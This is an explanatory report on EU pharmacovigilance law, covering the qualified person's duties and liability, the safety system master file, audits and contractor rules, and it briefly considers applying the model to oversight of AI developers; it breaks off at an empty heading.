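# Qualified persons for pharmacovigilance and inspectable safety systems, and their use as a model for AI developers

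## How drug companies must monitor medicines after sale

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, chiefly after they go on sale. In the European Union, the company licensed to sell a medicine (the marketing authorisation holder) does most of the daily work. It must gather reports of suspected side effects, assess them and pass them to public authorities by fixed deadlines. It must also name one qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, keep a master file that describes its monitoring system, and open that system to government inspectors.

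The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates pharmacovigilance across the EU. According to its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), EU pharmacovigilance law aims to prevent harm from medicines, including harm from uses outside their licence, and to give patients, health professionals and the public timely safety information.

### Why monitoring continues after approval

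A new medicine usually reaches the market after trials in a few hundred to a few thousand patients. Suppose it causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. In a trial that gives it to 3,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26%. If the investigators see none, they can rule out with 95% confidence only a rate above roughly 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of patients). Once a million people have taken the medicine, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about a hundred cases.

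Trials can also be too short to reveal some harms. A six-month trial cannot detect a cancer that takes five years to develop, or an effect on patients' children. Doctors have prescribed the epilepsy medicine valproate since the 1960s, but a possible link between fathers' use of it and developmental disorders in their children was still under evaluation at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, frail elderly people and patients who take several other drugs, all of whom may use the medicine later.

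Much of the evidence about such harms reaches the company first. Doctors and patients contact the manufacturer about its product, its sales staff visit clinics, and its contractors run helplines. The company also holds the trial data and knows how much of the medicine it has sold. Without that sales figure, it is hard to judge whether forty reports are many or few. According to EMA, companies sent 1,526,106 of the 1,765,581 post-approval reports that entered EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions, in 2025. That is 86%, but it overstates their role within Europe, because companies must send in serious cases from other continents while national authorities report only cases from their own territory. Excluding the 1,123,683 reports from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the companies' share is roughly 63%.

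### From a doctor's report to a new warning

In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor tells a company's sales representative on 1 June about a 54-year-old woman who came in with a severe infection and almost no white blood cells, six weeks after starting the company's medicine. The doctor has no firm view on the cause. Under EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, an unprompted report counts as a suspected reaction even if the person making it offers no opinion about the cause.

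A report qualifies for submission once it contains an adverse reaction, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The patient's age or sex is enough to make them identifiable, since the aim is to confirm that a real person exists. A remark that "twenty patients" had trouble does not qualify until the company can tie a reaction to a particular patient. If a company representative has all four elements on 1 June, that date is day zero, even if the representative forgets to tell the safety department until 10 June. The same rule covers contractors, so a company has good reason to train everyone who might hear of a reaction and to write reporting duties into its contracts.

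Safety staff then record the case in the doctor's own words and keep the company's interpretation separate. A medical reviewer decides whether the reaction is serious, meaning that it caused death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, threatened life, or was of comparable medical importance. This reaction is serious because the woman was admitted to hospital. The reviewer also asks whether test results support the diagnosis, whether another drug or illness could explain it, whether the timing fits, and what information is still missing. If the product's label does not mention the reaction, staff give the case priority for follow-up questions to the doctor.

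Article 107(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main medicines directive, gives a company 15 days to send EudraVigilance a serious case from anywhere in the world, and 90 days to send a non-serious case from within the European Economic Area. The woman's case is therefore due by 16 June. Under EMA's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025), a report is late if the database rejects a faulty file on day 14 and the company sends a corrected one on day 16. Important news about the patient, such as her death, starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report.

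The doctor could instead have reported to the national medicines regulator, known in EU law as the competent authority, which has the same 15-day and 90-day deadlines for passing the case on. Patients can report too, and those in the European Economic Area made 113,300 of the 2025 reports, 11% fewer than the year before.

The type of licence determines who studies the reports. The European Commission grants EU-wide licences on EMA's scientific advice, and EMA staff screen the data on those medicines. Competent authorities license most other medicines and share the screening. One country leads for each of 1,695 active substances on a shared list, and each authority also monitors any other medicines it has licensed nationally.

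A single report rarely proves that a medicine caused a reaction, because people who take medicines also fall ill for many other reasons. Screeners therefore look for combinations of medicine and reaction that are reported more often than expected from the rest of the database. One standard measure is the reporting odds ratio, (a/b) ÷ (c/d), where *a* is the number of reports that name both the medicine and the reaction, *b* is the number that name the medicine with other reactions, and *c* and *d* are the same two counts for all other medicines. If 20 of 1,000 reports on the medicine mention a collapse in white blood cells, against 2,000 of 1,000,000 reports on everything else, the ratio is about 10, which is high enough that someone should review the cases. Press coverage can inflate the ratio, and it cannot show how often a reaction occurs, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

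EMA staff close most of the potential signals that screening finds. A signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a reaction and that the link deserves investigation. Staff examined 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two-thirds of them from EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific journals. They closed 894, kept 99 under watch and had 175 still open at the end of the year. The remaining 33, together with 27 that national authorities had validated, went to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EMA committee that judges the safety of medicines already in use.

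For 26 of those 60 signals, the committee recommended new wording in the product information, which includes the leaflet in the box. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12, and 21 were unresolved at year's end. The remaining signal concerned elderly people who needed hospital care after a live chikungunya vaccine, and it led the Commission to trigger a formal review. One of the 26 was close to the imagined case and involved clozapine, an antipsychotic that doctors have long known can destroy white blood cells. After assessing a new aspect of that risk, the committee recommended changes to the product information and a letter to health professionals.

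Companies have contributed much less by detecting signals than by supplying reports, at least through the channel that EMA counts. Under a pilot that began in February 2018, companies searched EudraVigilance for signals on selected substances. By December 2025 companies had sent regulators 61 standalone signal notices. Regulators judged 13 to be valid, and one reached the committee. New Commission rules have since abolished the duty to send such notices, and the pilot has ended. The count excludes concerns that companies raised in other ways, such as in periodic safety reports or applications to change a label, so it is weak evidence that companies notice little. But it does suggest that regulators most need companies to send complete reports on time.

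### The person, the file and the inspection

Regulators cannot confirm from the database alone that they are getting these reports. To measure lateness, EMA compares the date a report arrived with the date the company says it received the information. In September 2025, the agency began emailing the results each month to the qualified persons at the 20 companies that send the most reports, and in December it extended the emails to all companies. The check relies on the company entering the correct date. If someone records 10 June as the day of receipt for the woman's case, a report sent on 20 June looks punctual, although it is four days late. If the representative never mentions the conversation, the company sends no report and EMA has nothing to check. A company that submits nothing in a given month gets no notice.

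To find failures of that sort, inspectors from national competent authorities have to go into the company and compare its call records, emails and contracts with what it sent to the authorities. They need a person who can answer for the company's monitoring system and a guide to it, and EU law requires the company to provide both. The qualified person oversees the system and is the authorities' point of contact. The master file describes how the system works, including the tasks handed to contractors. Companies must also register where they keep the file in an EU product database, which covered 6,503 licence-holding legal entities at the end of 2025.

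The qualified person, the file and the inspections would each be worth little without the others. If a company sells in thirty countries and pays outside firms to answer its phones, its qualified person cannot supervise those arrangements unless they are written down. The file goes out of date unless somebody has the duty and the authority to correct it. Inspectors use the file to decide where to look, and they put their questions to the qualified person. Without inspectors, the file would only be the company's description of itself, and the qualified person would have little more than persuasion to use on colleagues who would rather spend the money elsewhere. The Commission's detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 520/2012, reflect much of this reasoning. The recitals, reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, state that the file should support the company's own audits and the qualified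 person's supervision, and let national authorities verify compliance.

### How the rules developed

The requirement for a qualified person is much older than the requirement for a master file. It goes back to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/39/EEC* (1993), which member states had to apply before 1 January 1995. Under Article 29c, a company had to have an appropriately qualified person "permanently and continuously at his disposal". That person had to run a system that collected all reports at a single point in the Community, prepare the company's reports to the authorities, and answer their requests for information fully and promptly. The directive also set a 15-day limit for reporting serious reactions, but only those that a health professional had brought to the company's attention. Its chapter on pharmacovigilance did not require a master file or provide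 for inspections of a company's monitoring system.

EU legislators carried the requirement over into Directive 2001/83/EC. The original Article 23 of Regulation 726/2004 imposed the same duty on companies with EU-wide licences. In 2010, after the Commission had reviewed the whole system, legislators made larger changes through Regulation 1235/2010 and Directive 2010/84/EU, which have applied since July 2012. These laws introduced the master file, set up the risk assessment committee and, as EMA notes, gave patients in every member state a legal framework for reporting reactions themselves. Article 104 of the 2001 directive now contains both the qualified person and master file requirements, and it also binds companies with EU-wide licences.

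The legal basis is about to change again. The European Parliament gave final approval to a general reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions will not apply until December 2028, so companies will mostly work under the older legislation until then.

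### The question for AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, resemble drug companies in at least one way. Some harms appear only after release, when millions of people use a model in ways no tester tried, and the developer holds most of the usage logs, complaints and internal monitoring results that would reveal them. Each developer could be required to name a safety official who answers for the monitoring of its released models, and to keep a description of that monitoring for a public authority to inspect. Whether this would improve oversight depends partly on whether naming an individual changes what a company does, and partly on whether inspectors could learn enough from a developer's records to catch what it missed or left out. The drug system may not transfer well to AI, because developers revise their models often, while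 a medicine keeps the same composition for years. Drug regulators also share a settled definition of a serious reaction, whereas AI laws and codes define a serious incident in different ways.

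## The qualified person: duties, authority and liability

EU law makes one individual, the qualified person, responsible for a company's whole safety monitoring system, but it imposes most of the duties, and the penalties for neglecting them, on the company. The qualified person gets access to information, influence over how the system works and direct contact with regulators. How much the person can achieve with these depends on the company. Regulators can punish the qualified person in some countries but not in others.

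### What the law requires

Article 104(3) of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) obliges a company to have an appropriately qualified person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for establishing and maintaining the monitoring system. The company must send the person's name and contact details to the competent authority and EMA. Unlike the 1993 directive, the article does not list particular tasks, and most of the detail is now in guidance.

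That guidance is Module I of the EU's Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, which dates from 2012. Romania's medicines regulator, ANM (2013), adopted the final text as national guidance. The consultation draft, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for advice on how to meet them. The guidance uses "should" for most of the qualified person's specific powers.

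A company may run more than one monitoring system, for example one for vaccines and another for non-prescription medicines. Each system has exactly one qualified person, who must be an individual, not a firm or department. That person may live and work anywhere in the European Economic Area, including its three non-EU countries.

Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires only that the company ensure the qualified person has "adequate theoretical and practical knowledge". The role does not require a particular degree, an examination or a licence. Under Module I, the company should check that a candidate meets this standard before the appointment by reviewing their university qualifications, experience and knowledge of EU requirements. It should also train the person in its own system before they start.

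If the qualified person is not a doctor, a medically trained person must assist them, and the company must document that assistance. A pharmacist or a biologist can therefore hold the post, with a doctor helping to judge, for example, whether a patient's blood results fit the suspected reaction. The rule is slightly stricter than EMA's draft, which would have required only access to a medically trained person.

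The EU rules require the company to notify authorities of its choice, but they do not require official approval of the appointment. Some countries ask for more evidence. In Slovenia, SPOT's *Informative Notice*, published on the government's portal for businesses, lists a diploma, a certificate of knowledge and experience in pharmacovigilance, and proof of residence.

Module I makes the qualified person the authorities' single contact for safety questions 24 hours a day, and the company must have a deputy to cover absences. Callers should be able to reach the deputy through the qualified person's contact details, and the qualified person should make sure the deputy knows enough to do the job. The company also has to plan for urgent questions at night. For example, if only a database specialist can extract the figures a regulator wants, someone has to be able to reach that specialist.

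According to the industry guide *How to register a QPPV?*, a company has 10 calendar days to nominate a successor when its qualified person leaves. The old entry stays in EudraVigilance until the company has registered the new one, so the database may briefly list someone who no longer works there.

Article 104(4) of the directive also lets each competent authority ask for a national contact person who reports to the qualified person. National practice varies widely. In EMA's survey of these rules, the Czech Republic required a contact person from every licence holder, including those that did not sell their products there. Denmark had the power to require one but had never used it.

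### How much authority is "sufficient"

Under Article 10(2) of the implementing regulation, the company must ensure that the qualified person has "sufficient authority to influence" both its safety monitoring and its quality system, meaning the procedures, training, records and checks meant to keep the monitoring reliable. A job description must define the person's duties, and an organisation chart must show their place in the hierarchy. The regulation does not define "sufficient", and "influence" is weaker than "control". A company cannot comply by giving the title to a junior employee without influence, but it does not have to put the person on the board.

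Under Module I, the qualified person should have access to and authority over the master file, and enough authority over the monitoring system to change it. They should be able to see any information they consider relevant, including clinical trial results and safety data held by business partners. Managers should tell them about planned audits and send them the corrective and preventive action plan after each one, so they can check that the plan is carried out. The qualified person should also be able to trigger an audit.

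The module extends this influence to business deals, which can damage a monitoring system quickly. A company that buys medicines from a rival inherits their side-effect reports, unfinished safety studies and any backlog of unprocessed cases. The qualified person should be told of the purchase as early as possible in due diligence, the buyer's investigation before it commits. They may help decide what safety data to request and should have the authority to ask for changes to the contract's safety clauses, but under the module they cannot block the purchase.

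Regulators gave the qualified person more power over risk management plans between the draft and the final text. In these plans, a company sets out a medicine's known and possible risks and how it will study and reduce them. The draft gave the qualified person the task of "providing input" into the plans. Under the final list of responsibilities, the person should know their contents and have sufficient authority over them. Another passage in the final module still refers only to input, so a company that wanted to keep the role advisory could cite that passage.

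Regulators also narrowed the qualified person's duty to help review and sign off the protocols of post-approval safety studies. The draft covered all such studies, but the final version covers only those conducted in the EU or required by a risk management plan agreed there. A global company may run many other studies outside the EU, and its qualified person need only know about those that could be relevant to a medicine's safety.

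Neither the implementing regulation nor the module gives the qualified person a budget, a veto over sales or special protection against dismissal. The module makes managers responsible for providing enough staff, training and equipment. EU data protection law gives stronger guarantees to a comparable role, the data protection officer. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, and the officer must report directly to the highest level of management.

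### What the person does in practice

The qualified person does a different job from the staff who process reports. In the earlier case of the woman whose white blood cell count collapsed, a forgetful sales representative made the company's report four days late. The qualified person may never read that report, and in a large company with tens of thousands of cases a year, they could not read them all.

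The qualified person is responsible for noticing when the system fails. Under Module I, managers should give this person regular figures on how complete and punctual the company's reports are. If the figures show several late cases from the same sales team, the qualified person should ask why. Perhaps nobody trained the new representatives, or a contractor's helpline sends its notes only once a week. The qualified person can change the procedure, ask for an audit, and then check whether fewer reports are late. Wrong receipt dates can hide late reports, so the qualified person also needs audits that compare the database with emails and call notes.

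The qualified person should have an overview of the safety profile of every medicine the system covers, including any new concerns. They should know the conditions authorities have attached to each licence and what the company has done to reduce known risks, such as requiring blood tests before treatment. If the company receives more reports of severe drops in white blood cell counts, the qualified person contributes to its proposals for a new warning, an urgent restriction on use or a letter to doctors.

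The qualified person must ensure that safety documents reach the authorities as the law requires and that the data in them are correct and complete, but need not sign each page. For the medicine in the example, specialists might draft the periodic safety report and a statistician might check the patient numbers, while the qualified person would make sure that the process catches errors before the report goes out. The qualified person should also know whether the side-effect database has passed its technical tests, what failed during testing and how the company fixed it.

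When regulators ask for more information about a medicine's benefits and risks, the qualified person has to ensure a full and prompt answer. Module I adds a duty to provide "any other information" relevant to weighing those benefits and risks. This second duty applies even when regulators do not know what to ask. If an unpublished study points to liver damage, for example, the qualified person has a reason to send it even if no regulator has heard of it.

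Few people could do all this alone, so the module allows the qualified person to delegate particular tasks to trained and qualified staff under their supervision. A cardiologist might follow the company's heart medicines while an oncologist follows its cancer drugs. The company should document who does what. The qualified person still oversees the whole system and keeps an overview of every product's safety profile. If the cardiologist misses a new pattern of heart attacks, the qualified person has to answer for how the company chose, supervised and checked the cardiologist, but is not automatically to blame for the medical mistake.

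### When a contractor holds the role

The qualified person need not be an employee. A company may contract out the role to another organisation or to an individual, but a named person must hold the post. The same person may serve several companies, whether these share a monitoring system or each have their own, as long as he or she can meet all the obligations. Module I does not limit how many companies one person may serve.

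This arrangement suits small companies. A firm that sells three old painkillers may receive only a few dozen reports a year, too few to occupy a full-time specialist. A contractor who sees several companies' systems may also recognise a bad procedure sooner than someone who has worked in only one. Losing one client out of ten does less financial harm than losing a job, so a contractor might find it easier than an employee to deliver unwelcome news.

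Using an outside contractor as the qualified person also has drawbacks. A contractor who divides a five-day week equally among ten clients has half a day for each, and two clients may face urgent safety questions on the same day. Contractors also hear less of what is said in a company's meetings and informal conversations. They may compete for business on price, and a company that doesn't want to be challenged can choose one who asks few questions. The condition that the qualified person must be able to fulfil every obligation addresses the problem in principle, but the company and the contractor can both have a financial interest in judging that the condition is met.

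Under Article 11(2) of the implementing regulation, a company remains responsible for the quality of any safety work it subcontracts. Under Module I, ultimate responsibility for every monitoring task always remains with the company. The company therefore cannot excuse a late report on the grounds that its qualified person worked for another employer.

Since 12 February 2026, Implementing Regulation 2025/1466 has required contracts for safety work to set out each party's responsibilities, how the parties exchange safety data, and the arrangements for audits and inspections. According to the law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025), subcontractors must agree to audits by or for the company and to inspections by national authorities. Audits must also cover all the safety work of the company and its subcontractors over a defined period, with riskier activities audited more often.

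Sidley expected difficulties because it was unclear which outside parties counted as subcontractors and whether a company had to audit all of them directly, and because some service providers might resist. If the qualified person is a contractor, the company also has to arrange an audit of the person who oversees its monitoring system. Article 13 of the implementing regulation helps by barring auditors from checking matters they are directly involved in or responsible for. But the company still pays both the auditor and the qualified person, so an inspection by a public authority is more independent.

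### What "personally accountable" means

People in the industry often describe the qualified person as personally accountable. This is accurate across the EU in the sense that a named individual must explain the company's monitoring system to regulators, but EU law does not establish that the individual will be fined or prosecuted when the system fails.

Article 102(f) of the 2001 directive requires member states to ensure that a company which neglects its monitoring duties faces "effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties". It neither requires nor forbids penalties for the qualified person. In the example, the company has broken the 15-day rule even if the qualified person trained the representative properly and knew nothing of the conversation. National law determines whether anyone could also act against the qualified person.

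Germany comes closer than the EU rules to personal liability. Section 63a of its Medicines Act requires companies that market finished medicines to appoint a graduated-plan officer, or *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, named after the German authorities' official plan for responding to drug risks in stages. The officer, who must live in an EU member state, sets up and runs the monitoring system, collects and assesses reports of risks, and coordinates the response. The same person can also be the EU qualified person.

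The German Medicines Act requires the officer to be reliable as well as expert, which allows the authorities to consider a person's past conduct. It also makes the officer responsible for the company's risk notifications. Under a more general statute, the Act on Regulatory Offences, German authorities can fine someone whom a business has expressly commissioned to carry out its legal duties on their own responsibility. The Medicines Act caps fines for regulatory offences at €25,000, which is trivial for a large drug company but could be several months' pay for the officer.

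A German fine would normally still depend on fault. An officer who had set up a sound system that a sales representative ignored would have a good defence, but the defence would be much weaker if the officer knew for months that reports from a helpline were arriving late and did nothing. The German rules therefore give officers a reason to write down their warnings and requests for staff, as evidence that they acted.

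The United Kingdom kept the EU's model after Brexit and puts the main duty on the company. According to the MHRA's guide *Pharmacovigilance requirements*, regulation 182 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 requires each licence holder to have a qualified person. The rules on that person's knowledge and authority mirror Article 10 of the EU regulation. The Human Medicines Regulations also make it a criminal offence to breach safety monitoring duties, and a company officer who consented to the breach or caused it by neglect can be guilty along with the company. A qualified person who is a senior manager might count as an officer, though a contractor with no management post is less likely to.

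The two systems also differ on where the qualified person must live and work. The UK accepts someone based in the UK, the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA), whereas the EU does not generally accept someone based in the UK. A company that wants one person for both markets will therefore usually choose someone based in the EEA. It must then nominate a contact person in the UK who has access to the side-effect reports and the master file and can help the MHRA with questions and inspections. If that contact is away for more than a month, the company must appoint someone else and tell the MHRA within two weeks of the change.

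There is no well-known case of a European court or regulator punishing a qualified person for failing in that role. This is weak evidence that none exists, since small administrative fines attract little publicity. Courts have convicted individuals in drug companies under general criminal law. In 2021 a Paris court convicted the French company Servier of aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter over its diabetes drug Mediator, and gave its former deputy head, Jean-Philippe Seta, a suspended prison sentence. But his conviction did not rest on the duties of a qualified person.

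More personal liability would not necessarily make the role work better. A person who risks a fine has a stronger reason to resist an employer who wants to delay bad news. They also have a reason to spend time on paperwork that protects them, and capable people may refuse a job in which they could be punished for others' decisions. The effect depends largely on whether the person had the power to prevent the failure. If AI developers adopted a similar post, a law would have to specify separately who has authority and who is liable, because the European drug rules do not link the two.

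### Pay, budgets and foreign offices

The role's most obvious weakness is that the company pays the person who is supposed to find its faults. A new warning may reduce sales, and a qualified person who presses for one may worry about losing a bonus, a promotion or their job. EU rules do not require companies to separate the person's pay from commercial results.

A qualified person who loses an internal argument can still raise the concern with regulators, because they deal with regulators directly and have a duty to give them relevant safety information. A manager who tries to suppress a concern therefore takes a risk. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also protects employees and contractors from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law on medicines, provided they reasonably believe the information is true. If a company suddenly changes its qualified person, EMA can see the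 change because the company has to register a successor.

These protections are useful but limited. A company can replace its qualified person quickly and need not publish the reason. Whistleblower law helps mainly when there is a breach to report, but many important disputes are about judgement. For example, after six possible cases of liver damage, the qualified person may think a warning is necessary while the company's chief medical officer would rather wait for more data. It is possible that neither is breaking the law. The qualified person's best protection is then that the authority can see the six cases and judge for itself.

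Late reports may result from a shortage of staff, and the qualified person can usually ask for more staff but not hire them. The company controls the money and has the legal duty to provide enough trained people and to give the qualified person sufficient authority, so the role arguably still has force despite this limit. If the person asks in writing for four more case processors, receives one, and the backlog grows, the company will find it hard to tell inspectors that it did not know about the shortage.

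Foreign offices are harder for the qualified person to influence. The parent company may be in the United States or Japan, with a Brazilian subsidiary whose head answers to a regional sales director who has never met the qualified person. A serious case in Brazil must still be reported in the EU. Even within Europe, a national contact person who reports to the qualified person on safety matters may have a different boss who decides their pay and promotion.

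To help the qualified person oversee distant offices, Module I says they should have access to the safety procedures in force at every level of the organisation and to data from the company's partners. If the Brazilian office sends no reports for three months while selling 200,000 packs, the qualified person can ask whether patients had no reactions or staff failed to record them. But a qualified person based in Paris cannot order a manager in São Paulo to answer. They need head office to back them, and their place in the organisation chart is only a rough guide to whether it will.

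### What the new EU legislation changes

The reform of EU medicines law that Parliament approved in November 2026 seems to leave the role largely intact. It appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December, according to EPTRI. A March 2026 compromise text of the new directive from the Council of the EU refers to the qualified person in Article 99, which replaces the present Article 104. For licences that the UK grants for Northern Ireland, the text lets the qualified person live and work elsewhere in the UK, unless the company already has one who was resident and working in the EU on 20 April 2022. This exception makes sense only if the general residence requirement continues.

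Under Article 206 of the compromise text, member states would still have to set their own penalties for breaches of the directive, including its pharmacovigilance rules. These penalties could not be lighter than those for comparable breaches of national law. The article does not specify whether countries should punish individuals as well as companies, so the difference between Germany and its neighbours could persist.

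Revised guidance may affect the qualified person's daily work before the new directive does. In February 2026, EMA announced on its page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* that it would update the modules to reflect the 2025 amendments, but it listed no revised module for public consultation. Sidley's summary of those amendments mentions no change to the qualified person's qualifications or authority. Until the new directive applies, Article 104(3) remains the legal basis of the role.

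## The pharmacovigilance system master file

Article 104(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company to maintain its master file and make it available on request. The file describes the monitoring system more than any one medicine. For example, a reader could use it to find out which office assesses reports of liver damage, but would need a medicine's periodic safety reports to learn whether that medicine harms the liver.

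Until 2012, companies attached a detailed description of their monitoring system to each licence application, and had to apply to amend their licences when the description changed. The European Medicines Agency's *Module II pharmacovigilance system master file*, a presentation to a stakeholders' forum, shows that companies sent regulators the same description again with every application and amendment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/84/EU* (2010) replaced the detailed description with a brief summary. The applicant now names its qualified person, signs a statement that it has the means to do the work, and gives the address where the master file is kept.

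The company can update the full file without asking permission, which makes it easier to keep current. But regulators have no copy unless they request one, so they depend on the rules about accuracy and access.

### What the file contains

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* starts with the qualified person. The company's description of this person's responsibilities must show that he or she has sufficient authority over the monitoring system. The file must also include a short CV, proof of registration with EudraVigilance, contact details, the arrangements for absences, and the responsibilities of any national contact persons.

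The European Medicines Agency's guidance on the file is Module II of its Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, finalised in July 2012 and last revised in March 2017. The consultation draft, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module II* (2012), asks the company to include its organisation chart in the file and, if a contractor employs the qualified person, to name the contractor. If the chart puts the qualified person four levels below the head of sales, an inspector has a reason to ask how that person gets a procedure changed.

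The company must also list the sites where its staff or partners do eight kinds of work:

- collecting reports of side effects
- evaluating them
- entering them in the database
- writing periodic safety reports
- looking for signals
- preparing and carrying out risk management plans
- managing studies
- managing safety changes to the product information

EMA's draft adds a worldwide list of the places reports can come from, including studies, patient registries and support programmes that ended within the past two years. Companies can easily overlook some of these sources. For example, a company might pay nurses to visit patients who inject an arthritis medicine at home. The nurses hear about side effects every day, but they may not think of themselves as safety staff. If the programme is missing from the file, the safety department may not be collecting the nurses' reports.

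The file must describe the location and function of each computer system that handles safety information, who is responsible for it and whether it is fit for purpose. The draft guidance also covers testing, backups and change control. Proper testing should catch, for example, a database that calculates deadlines from the day someone enters a report instead of the day the company first heard of the case.

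The regulation next requires descriptions of how the company weighs each medicine's benefits and risks, runs its risk management plans, handles individual reports, prepares periodic reports, and informs doctors and the public about new concerns. It also requires a description of the quality system, including training, record-keeping and checks on performance. Much of this part consists of references. For example, the file gives the location of the training records instead of reproducing them. This keeps the file manageable and lets an inspector find the evidence.

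Under the draft guidance, the company should also show how punctual its 15-day and 90-day reports were over the past year, and list the safety changes to the product information that it knows are necessary but has not yet submitted. An old entry on that list could mean that patients are still reading a leaflet without a warning the company has already decided to add.

The last part of Article 2 covers work the company has subcontracted. Article 3 requires an annex, made up mostly of lists that change often.

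| Document in the annex | Example of what a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Medicines the file covers, with active substances and countries | Whether a medicine the company bought last year has joined the monitoring system |
| Written policies and procedures | Whether the company has a procedure for searching medical journals |
| Subcontracts, with products and territories | Which firm handles reports in Portugal |
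| Tasks the qualified person has delegated | Who follows the cancer medicines |
| Scheduled and completed audits | Which contractors nobody has audited |
| Performance indicators, if the company uses them | How the company measures lateness |
| Other master files the company holds | Whether vaccines have a separate system |
| Logbook of changes | Who altered the main text, and when |

Companies can start from a template. Pharma Deutschland, a German industry association, publishes one that reproduces much of EMA's wording. A template makes a company less likely to leave something out, but the company can also fill it in with standard phrases that describe a good monitoring system and bear little relation to its own.

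### Keeping the file accurate

Article 1 of the implementing regulation addresses that danger by requiring that the information be "accurate and reflect the pharmacovigilance system in place". A company may mention a database it intends to buy next year, but under EMA's draft it has to label the database as planned. A company can therefore break the law either by running a poor monitoring system or by describing a good one wrongly.

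The file must carry version control and the date of its last update. The logbook must cover changes from the past five years, with the date, the person responsible and, where appropriate, the reason. An inspector investigating a report that went missing in 2024 needs to know how the system worked then, and the current version of the file may describe a different database and contractor.

The legal duty to keep a logbook does not cover the annex lists or the qualified person's CV, contact details and back-up arrangements. A company could therefore take a planned audit off its schedule without making a logbook entry. The draft guidance partly closes this gap by calling for a dated history of changes to the file, including lists that the company updates regularly.

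The qualified person must have permanent access to the file. Under the draft guidance, the company should tell this person promptly about important changes, and a new qualified person should accept responsibility for the system in writing. The written acceptance makes it harder for either side to dispute who was responsible on a particular date.

### Access and location

A company must keep the file in the EU, either at the site where it does its main safety work or at the site where its qualified person works. If most of the work takes place outside the EU, the draft guidance points to the qualified person's site. The file can be electronic as long as staff can open it directly at the registered site and produce a clearly arranged printed copy.

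The file must be permanently and immediately available for inspection at that site, including during unannounced visits, according to EMA's draft. A regulator can also ask for a copy of all or part of the file at any time. Under Article 23(4) of the directive, the company must send it within seven days, and the company pays the cost. National authorities and EMA may also ask for copies of the logbook at regular intervals.

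A company can tidy up a neglected file in the seven days it has to respond to a request. If it keeps its records honestly, though, the logbook will show a cluster of changes made after the request arrived, and an inspector would learn from them what the company was worried about. The public can look up where a company keeps its file but has no general right to read it.

For medicines with EU-wide licences, the file's address also determines which country's competent authority becomes the supervisory authority and leads inspection. For example, a company that does its safety work in New Jersey but hires a contractor in Zagreb as its qualified person would keep the file in Zagreb, and the Croatian agency would supervise the company. If the company then replaced the contractor with someone in Dublin and moved the file there, the Irish agency would take over. The company would have to notify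 EMA immediately of the new qualified person and the file's new address.

This arrangement gives a company some influence over who supervises it, since the company chooses its qualified person. A company that wanted light supervision could look for a country with few inspectors. However, any national authority that has licensed one of its medicines can still ask for the file, and where a system covers only nationally licensed medicines, each national authority remains responsible for supervising it.

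### Contractors and audits

Since 12 February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) has required contracts for safety work to provide for audits and inspections, among other things. The 2012 article on subcontracting required a list of subcontracts but did not specify what those contracts should contain.

If a company hires a firm to process reports and that firm hires another to translate them, the second contract needs clauses equivalent to those in the first. The processing firm also needs the company's written consent before it subcontracts any safety task. Without that rule, the company might not know who was reading its reports, and the list of subcontracts in its master file would be incomplete.

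Under the new Article 13(1a), the company must audit a contractor, and competent authorities may inspect it, even if the existing contract does not mention audits or inspections. Mondaq's *Updates to the EU pharmacovigilance rules* notes that some of the 2025 changes arguably reflect what EU inspectors already expected. For a well-run company, much of the new work may be rewriting contracts.

The regulation requires a company's audits to cover all of its safety work over a period, but does not set the length of that period. A company might audit the firm that processes its reports every year, its helplines every second year and the firm that searches medical journals every fourth year. Over four years it would cover all three, and it would audit most often the work where a failure would do the most damage.

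The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IV* (2015) explains how to make such choices. A company should have an audit strategy for the next two to five years, a programme that normally covers one year, and a plan for each audit. Reasons to audit something sooner include a merger, high staff turnover, a new database, poor results in the previous audit, or the lack of any previous audit. The auditors have to obtain and evaluate evidence independently, so a questionnaire that a contractor fills in about itself does not count as an audit.

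Module IV grades audit findings as critical, major or minor. A critical finding is a fundamental weakness that harms the whole monitoring system or patients, creates a potential risk to public health, or seriously violates the rules. A major finding is a significant weakness that could harm patients, or a less serious violation. A minor finding is a weakness that auditors do not expect to affect the system or patients. The company must note critical and major findings in its master file, then prepare and carry out a corrective and preventive action plan. It may remove the note only when it has objective evidence that it has fully carried out the plan.

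The 2025 regulation also affects procedures that the master file describes. Every company must now monitor EudraVigilance and combine its data with information from other sources. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) says that companies should decide how often to monitor, in proportion to the risk, and explain in written procedures how they do it. An inspector can then compare the procedures with the searches that staff ran.

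### Recording fewer deviations

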